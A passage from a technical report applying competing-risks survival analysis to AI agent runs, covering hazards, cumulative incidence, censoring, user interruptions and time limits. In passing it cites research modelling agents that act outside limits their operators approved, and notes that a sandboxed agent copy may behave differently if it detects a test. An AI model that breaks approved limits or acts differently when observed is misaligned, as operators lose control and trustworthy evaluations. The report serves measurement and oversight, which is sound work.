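Recording the wrong cause for an ending leaves the overall survival curve unchanged, but recording the ending at the wrong time alters it. If an analyst misses a question the agent asked through a tool, they count two runs as one, which makes the agent look more independent and hides an intervention. Such mistakes can be more common in long runs, which give the agent more chances to ask questions, so the hand-checked sample should include plenty of long runs as well as short ones.

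## Hazards and cumulative incidence with several stopping causes

Once every run has a length and exactly one ending, an analyst can work out how likely a run is to end in a given way by a given time. Doctors face the same problem when they study how long patients stay on a drug. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* lists side effects, lack of effect, remission and pregnancy among the reasons patients stop.

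The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which ongoing runs stop for a given cause. The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has stopped for that cause by a given time. Confusing the two is a common mistake and can make an agent look much more successful than it is.

### Splitting the hazard by cause

The hazard is easiest to see in steps, where it is a simple proportion. Suppose that 100 runs are still going at the start of step 5. During that step, 20 end in completion, 2 in a human interruption, 2 in a clarification stop and 1 in failure. The cause-specific hazards at step 5 are then 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 0.25, which is the overall hazard, and the other 75 runs go on to step 6. If T is the step at which a run stops and D is the cause, the hazard of cause k at step t is

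h_k(t) = P(T = t and D = k, given T ≥ t)

The condition T ≥ t limits the calculation to runs that have not yet stopped, which statisticians call the runs at risk.

Clock time has no natural steps, so the definition uses a very short interval of length Δ and divides by it:

h_k(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δ and D = k, given T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks towards zero

This gives a rate per minute rather than a probability. At a constant overall hazard of 0.25 per minute, 22% of the runs in progress stop within the next minute. The figure is below 25% because fewer runs remain in progress as the minute passes.

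If the hazard for a cause is roughly constant, the analyst can estimate it by dividing the number of runs that ended from that cause by the total running time of all runs. For example, 1,000 runs averaging 4 minutes provide 4,000 minutes of running time. If 800 of them end in completion, the completion hazard is 800/4,000 = 0.20 per minute. The total includes the minutes from the other 200 runs because they could have been completed at any point before they stopped. If the hazard changes during a run, the analyst can do the same division separately for each stretch of time.

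### From hazards to probabilities

To complete at step 3, a run must first get through steps 1 and 2 without stopping for any reason. Suppose the hazards from the example above apply at every step. At step 1, 20% of runs complete. Only 75% reach step 2, where 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of all runs complete. A quarter of those that reach step 2 stop there, which leaves 56.25% to start step 3, where 0.5625 × 0.20 = 11.25% of all runs complete. No run can complete twice, so we can add the three figures to find that 46.25% of runs have completed by the end of step 3.

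The same reasoning gives the cumulative incidence of any cause k:

F_k(t) = the sum, over every step u from 1 to t, of S(u − 1) × h_k(u)

Here S(u − 1) is the probability that a run is still going after the previous step. In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral:

F_k(t) = ∫ S(u) × h_k(u) du, from u = 0 to u = t

Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, derive it the same way, by summing over short intervals the probability of surviving to the interval and then failing from cause k within it. They point out that S depends on the hazards of all the causes, so the cumulative incidence of each cause does too. If users start interrupting an agent sooner, for example, fewer of its runs reach completion within ten minutes, even if the agent works as fast as before.

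At any moment, a run is either still going or has ended from exactly one cause. The survival probability and the cumulative incidences must therefore add to one:

S(t) + F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … = 1

The survival curve and the cumulative incidences always sum to 100%. During step u, the survival curve falls by S(u − 1) times the overall hazard. The overall hazard is the sum of the cause-specific hazards, so the cumulative incidences together rise by the same amount. In the example, after three steps, 42.2% of runs are still going, 46.3% have ended in completion, 4.6% in interruption, 4.6% in a clarification stop and 2.3% in failure.

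When all the hazards are constant and add up to h, the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−ht), the mean run length is 1/h, and

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − e^(−ht))

*Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) uses this formula for an invented drug trial. The fraction h_k/h is the share of runs that will eventually end from cause k. The part in brackets is the share of runs that have ended from any cause by time t.

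### A slow agent with longer runs

Two invented agents, A and B, work on the same tasks with constant hazards per minute.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion hazard | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Human interruption hazard | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Clarification stop hazard | 0.02 | 0 |
| Failure hazard | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Overall hazard | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean run | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9th-percentile run | 28 minutes | 69 minutes |
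| Runs that eventually end in completion | 80% | 50% |
| Runs completed within ten minutes | 73% | 32% |
| Runs still going after ten minutes | 8% | 37% |

A completes 80% of its runs without anyone stepping in, while B completes only half. Within ten minutes, A has completed 0.80 × (1 − e^(−2.5)) = 73% of its runs and B has completed 0.50 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 32%. B still looks far more autonomous by run length, because its runs are two and a half times as long as A's, both on average and at the 99.9th percentile, the figure that Anthropic and others have published.

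B's runs are long mainly because it is slow to finish, which also gives other causes more time to stop them. B's interruption hazard, the chance that a user steps in during any given minute of a run, is only one and a half times A's. But users eventually interrupt 30% of B's runs and 8% of A's, because B's runs give them many more minutes in which to step in.

Restricting the comparison to completed runs would not help. When hazards are constant, the mix of endings is the same at every run length, so A's completed runs also average 4 minutes and B's average 10. Even among the longest 0.1% of B's runs, 30% end in interruption and 20% in failure.

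The share of runs that eventually end for each reason doesn't show how quickly they end, which matters to anyone who limits how long they run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies these methods to agents that act outside the limits their operators approved. In one example, an agent is equally likely to break its limits or complete the task properly at each attempt, and nothing else can end the run. Half of all runs will eventually end with the agent breaking its limits, whatever the size of the hazards. Within ten attempts, however, the figure is about 9% if each hazard is 0.01 and about 45% if each is 0.10. A share of runs is therefore much more useful when reported with the time or number of steps it covers.

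### Why shorter runs can be better or worse

Changing one of A's hazards at a time shows how little the mean run length reveals about the cause of a change.

| | Mean run | Completion | Interruption or clarification stop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A as above | 4.0 minutes | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Clarification stop hazard raised from 0.02 to 0.10 | 3.0 minutes | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| Completion hazard doubled from 0.20 to 0.40 | 2.2 minutes | 89% | 9% | 2% |

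If A starts asking many more questions, its mean run falls from 4 minutes to 3, and the share of runs that need a person more than doubles. If A instead works twice as fast, its mean run falls further, to 2.2 minutes, but the share that needs a person drops by almost half. Someone who saw only the mean run lengths would conclude that A had become less autonomous in both cases, especially when it worked faster.

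Cumulative incidence can mislead too, because a change in one hazard alters the incidence of every cause. Suppose a developer starts with the version of A that asks many questions and trains it to ask fewer, which returns the clarification stop hazard from 0.10 to 0.02. The share of runs that people interrupt rises from 6% to 8%, even though the interruption hazard is unchanged. Fewer runs end early with a question, so more last long enough to be interrupted.

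Koller and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial with the same pattern. Patients on a placebo have a hazard of 1 for the disease under study and 0.5 for death from other causes, so a third of them eventually die from other causes. A treatment that halves the disease hazard raises that share to half, although it doesn't change the hazard of death from other causes. Another treatment cuts the disease hazard by 40% and the hazard of other deaths by 20%, but the share who die from other causes still rises from a third to 40%.

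Koller and colleagues therefore recommend cause-specific hazards for studying a treatment's effects and cumulative incidence for predicting patients' outcomes. The same division works for agents. A developer should use the interruption hazard to check whether users have become less patient with an agent, and a manager should use the cumulative incidence to predict how many of tomorrow's runs will need a person.

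### The Aalen–Johansen estimate by hand

When some runs are censored, an analyst can't get the cumulative incidence just by counting endings. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, solved this problem for a single kind of event, with the method used earlier to draw the survival curve for five runs. Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, extended it to anything that moves between a limited number of states. A run has one starting state, "still going", and one final state for each stopping cause. In this simple case, their method reduces to the formula for F_k(t), with each hazard replaced by a proportion counted from the log:

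F_k(t) = the sum, over every ending time up to t, of S just before that time × (endings from cause k / runs at risk)

S is the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve for stopping for any reason. Ten invented runs, two of them censored, show the calculation.

| Minute | What happened | Runs at risk | Added to that cause | S(t) just after | Completion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | completion | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
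| 2 | human interruption | 9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | completion | 8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | completion | 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | still going when the data end | 6 | none | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 6 | clarification stop | 5 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 8 | completion | 4 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 9 | still going when the data end | 3 | none | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 12 | failure | 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
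| 15 | human interruption | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

At minute 8, for example, the survival curve is at 0.48 and one of the four runs at risk ends in completion. The analyst adds 0.48 × 1/4 = 0.12 to the incidence of completion and subtracts the same amount from the survival curve. By minute 15, the cumulative incidences add to one, as they should: 0.42 for completion, 0.28 for interruption, 0.12 for clarification stops and 0.18 for failure.

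Each run starts with a weight of 0.10. The log of one run cuts off at minute 5, so nobody knows how that run ended. The method divides that run's weight equally among the five runs still going, which raises each of their weights to 0.12. Another run's log cuts off at minute 9, and dividing its weight between the last two runs raises theirs to 0.18 each.

Dropping the two censored runs would put completion at 50% (4 of 8), and counting them as not completed would put it at 40% (4 of 10). If no runs are censored, the estimate is just the number of endings from a cause divided by the total number of runs, as Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007) explain in *Tutorial in biostatistics*.

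Step logs usually contain many ties, since hundreds of runs may stop at step 3. The formula allows for ties, so if 12 of 200 runs at risk end in completion at the same step, the fraction is 12/200. If some runs end and others drop out of the data at the same step, Kaplan and Meier count the endings first.

Step caps raise a similar question about how to record a run's ending. Bouke treats a run that uses up a fixed budget of attempts as censored, whereas this report's definitions class it as a limit stop. If every run has the same cap, this choice doesn't affect the results for other causes up to the cap. Recording limit stops as a separate cause assigns them the probability that censoring would leave in S. Counting them as failures does affect the results, because it mixes agents that broke down with agents that reached the cap. Bouke's audit of 102 safety evaluations of agents found that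 79 counted limit stops as failures.

So far, researchers have mostly applied survival analysis to agents whose runs can end in only one way. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the event is the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and agents that have made no claim by step 20 are censored. An ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve is enough for this case. Extending the method to several causes requires better records but little new mathematics. Estimating all the competing hazards requires knowing, among other things, how each run ended and at which attempt, and none of the evaluations in Bouke's audit reported everything needed.

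### The Kaplan–Meier error

If an analyst treats completion as the only event and all other endings as censored, one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve overstates the probability of completion whenever other causes end runs before they can be completed.

For the ten runs above, the shortcut multiplies the survival fractions at the four completions, 9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 3/4 = 0.51, and gives a completion probability of 49%. The correct figure is 42%. The shortcut does worse for the other causes, giving 20% for clarification stops and 50% for failure. It gives 100% for interruption because the last run in the data ended in one. The four supposed probabilities add up to 219%.

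The error arises because the shortcut treats an interrupted run as if it might yet be completed. A user interrupted one run at minute 2, and the shortcut spreads that run's weight over the eight runs that were still going. This would be sensible if logging had stopped before the run ended, but we know the user ended it. Putter and colleagues make the same point about patients. Someone who has died from another cause can never have the event under study, but the shortcut treats that person as if they still could.

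With constant hazards, the shortcut amounts to using 1 − e^(−h_k t), which leaves out every hazard except the one under study. For agents A and B it gives these results:

| | Correct | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A, completed within 10 minutes | 73% | 86% |
| B, completed within 10 minutes | 32% | 39% |
| A, interrupted within 10 minutes | 7% | 18% |
| B, interrupted within 10 minutes | 19% | 26% |
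| A, completed within 60 minutes | 80% | almost 100% |
| B, completed within 60 minutes | 50% | 95% |

The error is small at first. Within one minute, A completes 17.7% of its runs and the shortcut gives 18.1%. The error grows as other causes remove more runs, and by an hour the shortcut makes B look nearly as reliable as A, although B completes only half its runs. The error is also proportionally larger for rarer causes. At ten minutes, the shortcut's estimate of A's interruption rate is more than double the actual rate, because completions end most of A's runs before anyone interrupts. The dermatology guide suggests considering methods for competing risks when the competing events are at least as common as the event under study. Interruptions of coding agents nearly always meet this condition, because they end only a few percent of runs.

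The error can be large in practice. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV until they developed AIDS or the virus changed to a form with a worse outlook, whichever came first. After 13 years, the shortcut gave probabilities of 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the change in the virus, which add up to more than 100%. The correct probabilities were 40.8% for AIDS, 37.5% for the change in the virus, and 21.7% for neither.

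The error can also distort comparisons between groups. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease in about 156,000 Danish patients with a blood clot in a vein and in a matched group from the general population.

| | Patients with a clot | Matched group | Difference |
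|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 30.7% | 23.2% | 7.5 points |
| Aalen–Johansen | 23.5% | 20.2% | 3.3 points |

The shortcut more than doubles the difference between the groups. It inflates the risk more for patients with a clot because 48% of them died of other causes during follow-up, compared with 30% of the matched group. Two agents could show a similarly false gap in completion rates if users interrupted one much more often than the other.

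The mistake is common even among experienced researchers. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in leading medical journals, chosen because their patients were at risk of several outcomes, and found the mistake in 24.

Kaplan and Meier defined their target as the proportion of items that would survive past a given time "in the absence of such losses"; they did not present their estimate as the probability of an event when other events can prevent it. They also noted that an analyst could swap the roles of event and loss to study each kind of event in the absence of the others. For agent A, the 86% is therefore an estimate of the share of runs that would be completed within ten minutes if nothing else stopped them. This reading also assumes that runs stopped in other ways would otherwise have been completed at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful when people interrupt agents that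 are stuck.

Treating other endings as censored is correct for estimating a cause-specific hazard. A run leaves the group at risk when it stops for any reason, and the completion hazard depends only on how many of the remaining runs are completed. Andersen and colleagues recommend analysing the hazards this way, one cause at a time. But an analyst cannot convert a single hazard into a probability without the hazards of all the other causes.

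## How long would the agent have run if nobody had stopped it?

When a preset limit or a user stops a run early, the log records how long the agent ran but not how much longer it would have continued. Preset limits usually make this only slightly harder to estimate, because they stop every run at the same point, whatever the agent is doing. Users often interrupt an agent because of how the run is going, so the runs they stop may differ from the ones they leave alone.

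### Limits fixed in advance

Suppose a company stops every run after 20 minutes. A run that needed one more minute and a run that would have looped all night both end at minute 20. Because the cap applies to good and bad runs alike, it doesn't change the survival curve or the cumulative incidences up to that point, but there are no data beyond it. Statisticians call this administrative censoring. It is usually non-informative, which, according to *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, means that knowing when observation stopped gives no extra information about what would have happened next.

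An agent that knows it has a 20-minute limit may behave differently, for example by rushing to finish at minute 19. Bouke points out that the estimates then remain correct for runs with a 20-minute limit but may not apply to runs with a 60-minute one. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in Bouke's audit, 90 do not state whether the agent knew its limit.

Even a limit fixed in advance can bias estimates of how long agents would have run. If users set higher caps for harder tasks, the runs stopped at minute 10 are mostly easy ones, and the runs still going at minute 30 don't show how long those easy runs would have lasted. A spending limit stops runs at different times, depending on how fast they use tokens. If stuck agents use tokens faster, the limit removes them early, and the remaining runs make agents seem less likely to get stuck than they are. Measuring those runs in dollars instead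 of minutes solves this problem, because every run then reaches the limit at the same point.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) may show a similar effect across a whole experiment. The study ran the same models in different harnesses on 80 coding tasks, and a spending limit halted it partway through. For the four main combinations of model and harness, success rates at the halt were about five percentage points higher than the final rates. The early figures were probably missing slow runs, though Arjmandi cautions that two snapshots are not enough to establish the cause.

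### Counting limit stops as failures

Arjmandi's experiment also stopped any run still going after 20 minutes. The original plan counted a timeout as a failure, but the grading program tested whatever code changes the agent had made by then, and 22 of the 81 runs that reached the limit passed.

| Model and harness | Graded runs | Stopped at 20 minutes | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness | 159 | 1 | 0 |
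| Claude Opus 4.8, independent harness | 160 | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness | 160 | 0 | none to test |
| GPT-5.5, independent harness | 160 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, independent harness | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, independent harness | 73 | 29 | 5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 78 of 159 runs (49%) in Anthropic's harness and 80 of 160 (50%) in the independent one. Under the original rule, which counted every timeout as a failure, the independent harness would drop to 69 of 160 (43%), and Anthropic's would appear to lead by six points. The independent harness was slower, but it did not produce less correct code on these tasks.

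The 22 passing runs still count as limit stops because the agent had not presented the work as finished. It might have been about to finish, or it might have gone on to break code that already worked. Arjmandi has no record of when the correct code first appeared, so it is unknown how much of the 20 minutes the agent needed.

Leaving out the runs stopped by the time limit would make the typical run look too short. In the independent harness, the median completed run of Claude Opus 4.8 took 596 seconds, but 32 other runs were still going at the 1,200-second limit, so the median for all runs must be longer. For DeepSeek V3.2, the median of 943 seconds covers only 14 completed runs; another 29 reached the limit and 30 ended in an error.

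In Bouke's audit, 79 evaluations did not separate runs stopped by a limit from failures. Some of them never mention the distinction, so their evaluators may have recorded it without publishing it. Another ten made the distinction only partly and one was unclear, and counting these would raise the total to 90. The judgement is not always easy, since a second reader who checked 30 of the evaluations agreed with the first on this kind of question only about three quarters of the time. Even so, readers of most of these evaluations cannot tell whether an agent failed or ran out of time.

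### Why people interrupt

An analyst who treats interruptions like a preset limit assumes independence, meaning that at any given minute, the runs users interrupt would have gone on to finish, fail or ask a question at the same rates as the runs users leave alone. The reasons Anthropic collected make this doubtful.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What might have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
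| To supply missing context or a correction | 32% | The agent finishes the wrong work, or gets stuck |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | The run continues for a long time |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | The agent finishes soon, or does more than the user needs |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | The agent finishes soon |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Much the same as in other runs |

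Only the last reason, which accounts for one interruption in twenty, fits the assumption of independence well. The others bias the estimate in opposite directions. These biases might cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions.

The timing of interruptions supports the same conclusion. In SWE-chat, users often interrupted just after the agent had submitted a plan, when nearly all of the editing was still to be done, so these interruptions tend to cut short runs that would have been long. Counting them as clarification stops doesn't solve the problem, because clarification stops would then be cutting short the same runs.

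Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to update a README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Without the interruption, the agent might well have finished its run, but the user would not have accepted the result. Anyone asking what would have happened therefore needs to specify whether any completion counts or only an accepted one.

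Some of the dependence between interruption and run length comes from the tasks. In SWE-chat, users more often interrupted runs about writing code, which also tended to be longer. Anthropic found more interruptions on complex tasks. An analyst can largely remove this dependence by comparing runs on similar tasks, but that wouldn't account for an agent that hangs on an easy task.

### What the logs cannot settle

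*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that we can't measure how interruptions and completions are related, or correct for it, without further assumptions, no matter how much data we have.

The proof assumes that every individual has a separate stopping time for each cause. An agent's run, for example, might have a completion time of 12 minutes and an interruption time of 7 minutes. The log would record only the earlier time, 7 minutes, and its cause. An analyst therefore can't tell from the log whether runs with longer completion times tend to be interrupted earlier, because that would require both times for the same run.

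Tsiatis showed that independent stopping times can exactly reproduce any pattern of recorded endings. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is badly wrong. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of individuals would survive past time 10 if the first cause of death were the only one. An analyst with unlimited data who assumed independence would estimate 14%.

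In the previous section's example, users interrupt 8% of agent A's runs and 30% of agent B's. If interruptions are independent of the other reasons for stopping, the analyst can remove them by setting the interruption hazard to zero and leaving the other hazards unchanged. A's completion hazard is then 0.20 out of a total of 0.23, so A would eventually complete 0.20/0.23 = 87% of its runs. B would complete 0.05/0.07 = 71%.

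| Runs that eventually end in completion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| As logged, with interruptions | 80% | 50% |
| Without interruptions, assuming independence | 87% | 71% |
| Without interruptions, if users stopped only runs that would never have finished | 80% | 50% |
| Without interruptions, if users stopped only runs that would have finished | 88% | 80% |

All three assumptions are compatible with the same log. Letting B's runs continue could raise its completion rate by 30 points if its users are just impatient, but would not raise it at all if they are good at spotting hopeless runs.

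Run length is even harder to estimate. B's median logged run lasts 6.9 minutes. Without interruptions, the median would be 9.9 minutes if interruptions were independent of when runs would otherwise have ended. It would stay at 6.9 minutes if every interrupted run would have stopped at that moment anyway, and rise to 12.5 minutes if every one would have gone on forever. The 99.9th percentile has no upper bound, because 30% of B's runs might have continued indefinitely.

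In real logs too, interruptions make the length of the longest runs more uncertain than the median. Users interrupted 4.5% of the Claude Code runs in SWE-chat. Without interruptions, the median would be at most the current 54.5th percentile, so it would barely change. The 99.9th percentile, the most widely quoted figure on run length, would be at least the 55 minutes that Baumann and colleagues report, but the log can't provide an upper limit because users interrupted far more than 0.1% of runs.

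Some statisticians object to imagining a separate stopping time for each cause. *Understanding competing risks* lists the main criticisms: nobody can observe these times or identify how they depend on each other, and they may not help to answer the original question. In medicine, asking when a patient would have died of cancer if a heart attack had not killed them first can seem like pure speculation. The objection is weaker for software, because a developer can copy an agent and let the copy continue.

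### Bounds without assumptions

The extreme cases for A and B are examples of the bounds that Peterson published in 1976. The lower bound assumes that none of the interrupted runs would have reached completion, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. The same reasoning works for any time limit:

F_completion(t) ≤ completed by time t without interruptions ≤ F_completion(t) + F_interruption(t)

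B completes 32% of its runs within ten minutes, and users interrupt another 19% in that time, so without interruptions B would complete between 32% and 51% of its runs within ten minutes. These bounds depend on correct records of how and when each run ended, but not on any assumption about why people interrupt.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of interrupted runs, so it is narrow for most coding agents and wide for an agent like B. Even wide bounds can be enough to compare two agents. Without interruptions, A would eventually complete at least 80% of its runs, and B at most 80%, so A does at least as well as B, whatever the users' reasons for interrupting.

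Researchers have used similar models to study deaths from cancer and heart disease. As *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* explains, the two diseases probably share causes, so the fall in deaths from heart disease may be partly responsible for the rise in deaths from cancer. Similarly, if a new feature led users to interrupt less, failures might increase because more of the runs that were going badly would last long enough to fail, even though the agent had not changed.

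### Trying out different degrees of dependence

An analyst can also vary the assumed dependence between full independence and the extremes, and see how the answer changes. Slud and Rubinstein's *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (1983) describes the dependence with a single ratio. For agents, this is the rate at which interrupted runs would have gone on to completion, divided by the rate at which uninterrupted runs complete. A ratio of 1 gives the ordinary Kaplan–Meier result, and ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds.

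If the hazards of clarification stops and failure stay the same, the ratio has the following effect on agents A and B.

| Completion rate of interrupted runs, relative to others | A eventually completes | B eventually completes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 80% | 50% |
| Half as fast | 86% | 67% |
| The same | 87% | 71% |
| Twice as fast | 87% | 75% |
| Infinitely fast | 88% | 80% |

At half speed, B's interrupted runs would have a completion hazard of 0.025 and a failure hazard of 0.02. About 56% of them would finish, which adds 0.30 × 56% = 17 points to the 50% completion rate in the log.

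Restricting the ratio to between one half and two shrinks B's range from 30 points to 8. The range also narrows in Slud and Rubinstein's medical example, which estimates how likely patients were to avoid a fatal heart attack for 51 months when they could die of other cardiovascular causes first. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31%, Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%, and ratios between one half and two gave 26% to 36%. But the narrower range is only as reliable as the reasons for restricting the ratio. An agent stuck in a loop might have almost no chance of finishing, which would put its ratio well below one half.

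Slud and Rubinstein also tested how inaccurate the ordinary estimate becomes when some groups of patients are more likely both to die and to leave the study. They found noticeable errors only when the link was strong and many patients left. With about two thirds of observations censored, the ordinary estimate was 31% when true survival was 20%. When the groups most likely to die were least likely to leave, the estimate was 9%. The ordinary estimate of the completion rate should therefore be close for a coding agent whose users interrupt one run in twenty, at least if the agent's other endings are recorded properly.

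A sensitivity analysis can also cover runs that were never logged, such as those in the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat. The recorded sessions average a success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

### Weighting by the probability of interruption

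If the log records what prompted people to interrupt, an analyst can use similar uninterrupted runs to estimate how long the interrupted ones would have lasted. This method, called inverse probability weighting, weights each uninterrupted run by one divided by its probability of not being interrupted.

Suppose 100 runs are still going at minute 5. In 80, the agent is making progress, and in the other 20 it keeps repeating a command that fails. Users then interrupt some runs of each kind.

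| | Making progress | Repeating a command |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at minute 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Interrupted | 8 | 15 |
| Left alone | 72 | 5 |
| Left alone and completed | 63 | 1 |
| Weight of each run left alone | 80/72 = 1.11 | 20/5 = 4 |

Of the 77 runs that users left alone, 64 (83%) finished. This rate is too high because users had already stopped most of the stuck runs. After weighting, 63 of the completions count as 70 and the other counts as 4, so the estimate is 74 completions out of 100 runs.

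The method assumes that when runs look alike in the log, users choose which to interrupt for reasons unrelated to how the runs would have turned out. The most common reason Anthropic reports for interrupting, supplying missing context, is a problem for this assumption because those users know something that is not yet in the log. For example, two runs may look identical until one user notices that the agent is using an outdated design. The log records that user's correction afterwards, but it has no matching message for runs that nobody interrupted.

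Weighting also works only if some runs of every kind continue. If users had interrupted all 20 repeating runs in the example, there would be none to weight. A single completion among those runs contributes four percentage points, so a little luck would change the estimate considerably.

Information about tasks and users can also make it possible to identify the separate stopping times, under conditions set out in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). The result holds for two families of statistical model, so an analyst who relies on it makes an assumption about the mathematical form of the hazards instead of one about people's reasons for stopping the agent.

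### Letting a copy continue

The most direct way to find out how long the agent would have run is to save its state when a user interrupts it and let a copy continue in a sandbox, an environment where it cannot affect real systems. The state includes the conversation, the files and any programs still running. The copy only needs to run until it next stops, so nobody has to imitate the user's later messages, but the sandbox needs a rule for handling permission prompts.

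A developer can estimate how many interrupted runs would have reached completion by continuing a random sample of them. Suppose 500 of B's 1,000 runs reach completion and users interrupt 300. The developer continues copies of 100 interrupted runs, chosen at random, and 40 reach completion. Applying that 40% to all 300 gives 120 extra completions, so B would complete about 62% of its runs if nobody interrupted it. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, compared with Peterson's range of 50% to 80%. The developer could also show the finished work to the original users and ask whether they would have accepted it.

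This approach assumes that the sandbox behaves like the real environment, but a copy may reach a website that has since changed, or lack access to a company database. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. A language model can act differently from the same starting point, so one copy shows only one way the run might have gone.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, rebuilt 89 recorded coding sessions so that new agents could attempt the same work. A language model played the user, guided by what the real user had wanted and objected to. But the new agents started each session from the beginning, so the study shows how another agent might have handled the work, not how an interrupted run would have continued.

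The simulated users also resembled the real ones only roughly. Single replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user wrote, and sets of three consecutive replies scored 45. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. These differences matter little for a copy that only runs to its next stop, but they make simulations of whole sessions less reliable.

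Kim and colleagues could use only sessions that an agent could redo without outside resources, and a study of continued runs would face a similar restriction. When they ranked five models, they also excluded seven of 65 tasks because an agent could not finish within the time limit. Excluding them may favour slow models, since slowness matters most on those tasks.

Arjmandi's experiment had more of what is needed to continue a stopped run. Each run had its own virtual machine, and the system kept a complete event log that it could use to resume the run. But the experiment did not continue the 81 runs that reached the time limit. Continuing them would be a good first test of the method, because no user had interrupted them and researchers could check the final code with the hidden tests.

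### Deciding which question to ask

Medical researchers had similar arguments about patients who stop taking a drug partway through a trial. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, adopted a guideline called ICH E9(R1). It calls stopping early an intercurrent event, which is an event after treatment starts that affects what the outcome means or whether it can be measured. Under the guideline, researchers should decide how to treat these events before they choose a statistical method, and it describes five strategies for doing so. We can apply each strategy to interruptions to answer a different question about agent B.

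| Strategy | Question about agent B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | How many runs does B complete without an interruption? | 50% |
| Hypothetical | How many would B complete if nobody interrupted? | 71% under independence, otherwise 50% to 80% |
| While on treatment | How fast does B complete runs while users leave it alone? | 0.05 per minute |
| Treatment policy | How many tasks get done in the end, with or without interruptions? | Requires following the task into later runs |
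| Principal stratum | How does B compare with A on tasks where users would interrupt neither? | Requires knowing what users would have done with the other agent |

The composite strategy counts an interruption as an unsuccessful outcome, and the cumulative incidence directly measures what this strategy targets. The while-on-treatment strategy leads to the cause-specific hazard. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that this hazard can be estimated without imagining a world where the competing event doesn't exist.

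The treatment-policy strategy is often closest to what users care about. If a developer interrupts B to mention the right database and B finishes the job in its next run, the task has succeeded, but the composite strategy still counts the original run as a failure. An agent that is easy to correct could therefore score badly under the composite strategy and well under the treatment-policy strategy.

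Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Whether that is true depends on what interrupted runs would have done if they had continued. We also have to specify why the user doesn't interrupt. A user who has gone to lunch can't answer the agent's questions or approve its commands, while a user who has agreed not to interrupt can still do both. The difference might be small for B, which never asks questions, but for an agent that often needs permission, the same log could lead to very different estimates for the two users.

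## How the risk of stopping changes during a run

Agents A and B in the earlier examples had constant hazards, so a run that had lasted thirty minutes was as likely to stop within the next minute as one that had just started. Real hazards could fall during a run if agents that get past early difficulties tend to stay on course, or rise if small mistakes pile up. Most research on this question uses METR's test results, which record only whether an agent succeeded or failed and measure a task's length by the time a person would need.

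### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR sets the length of each one. Professionals attempt the task, usually about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

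P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

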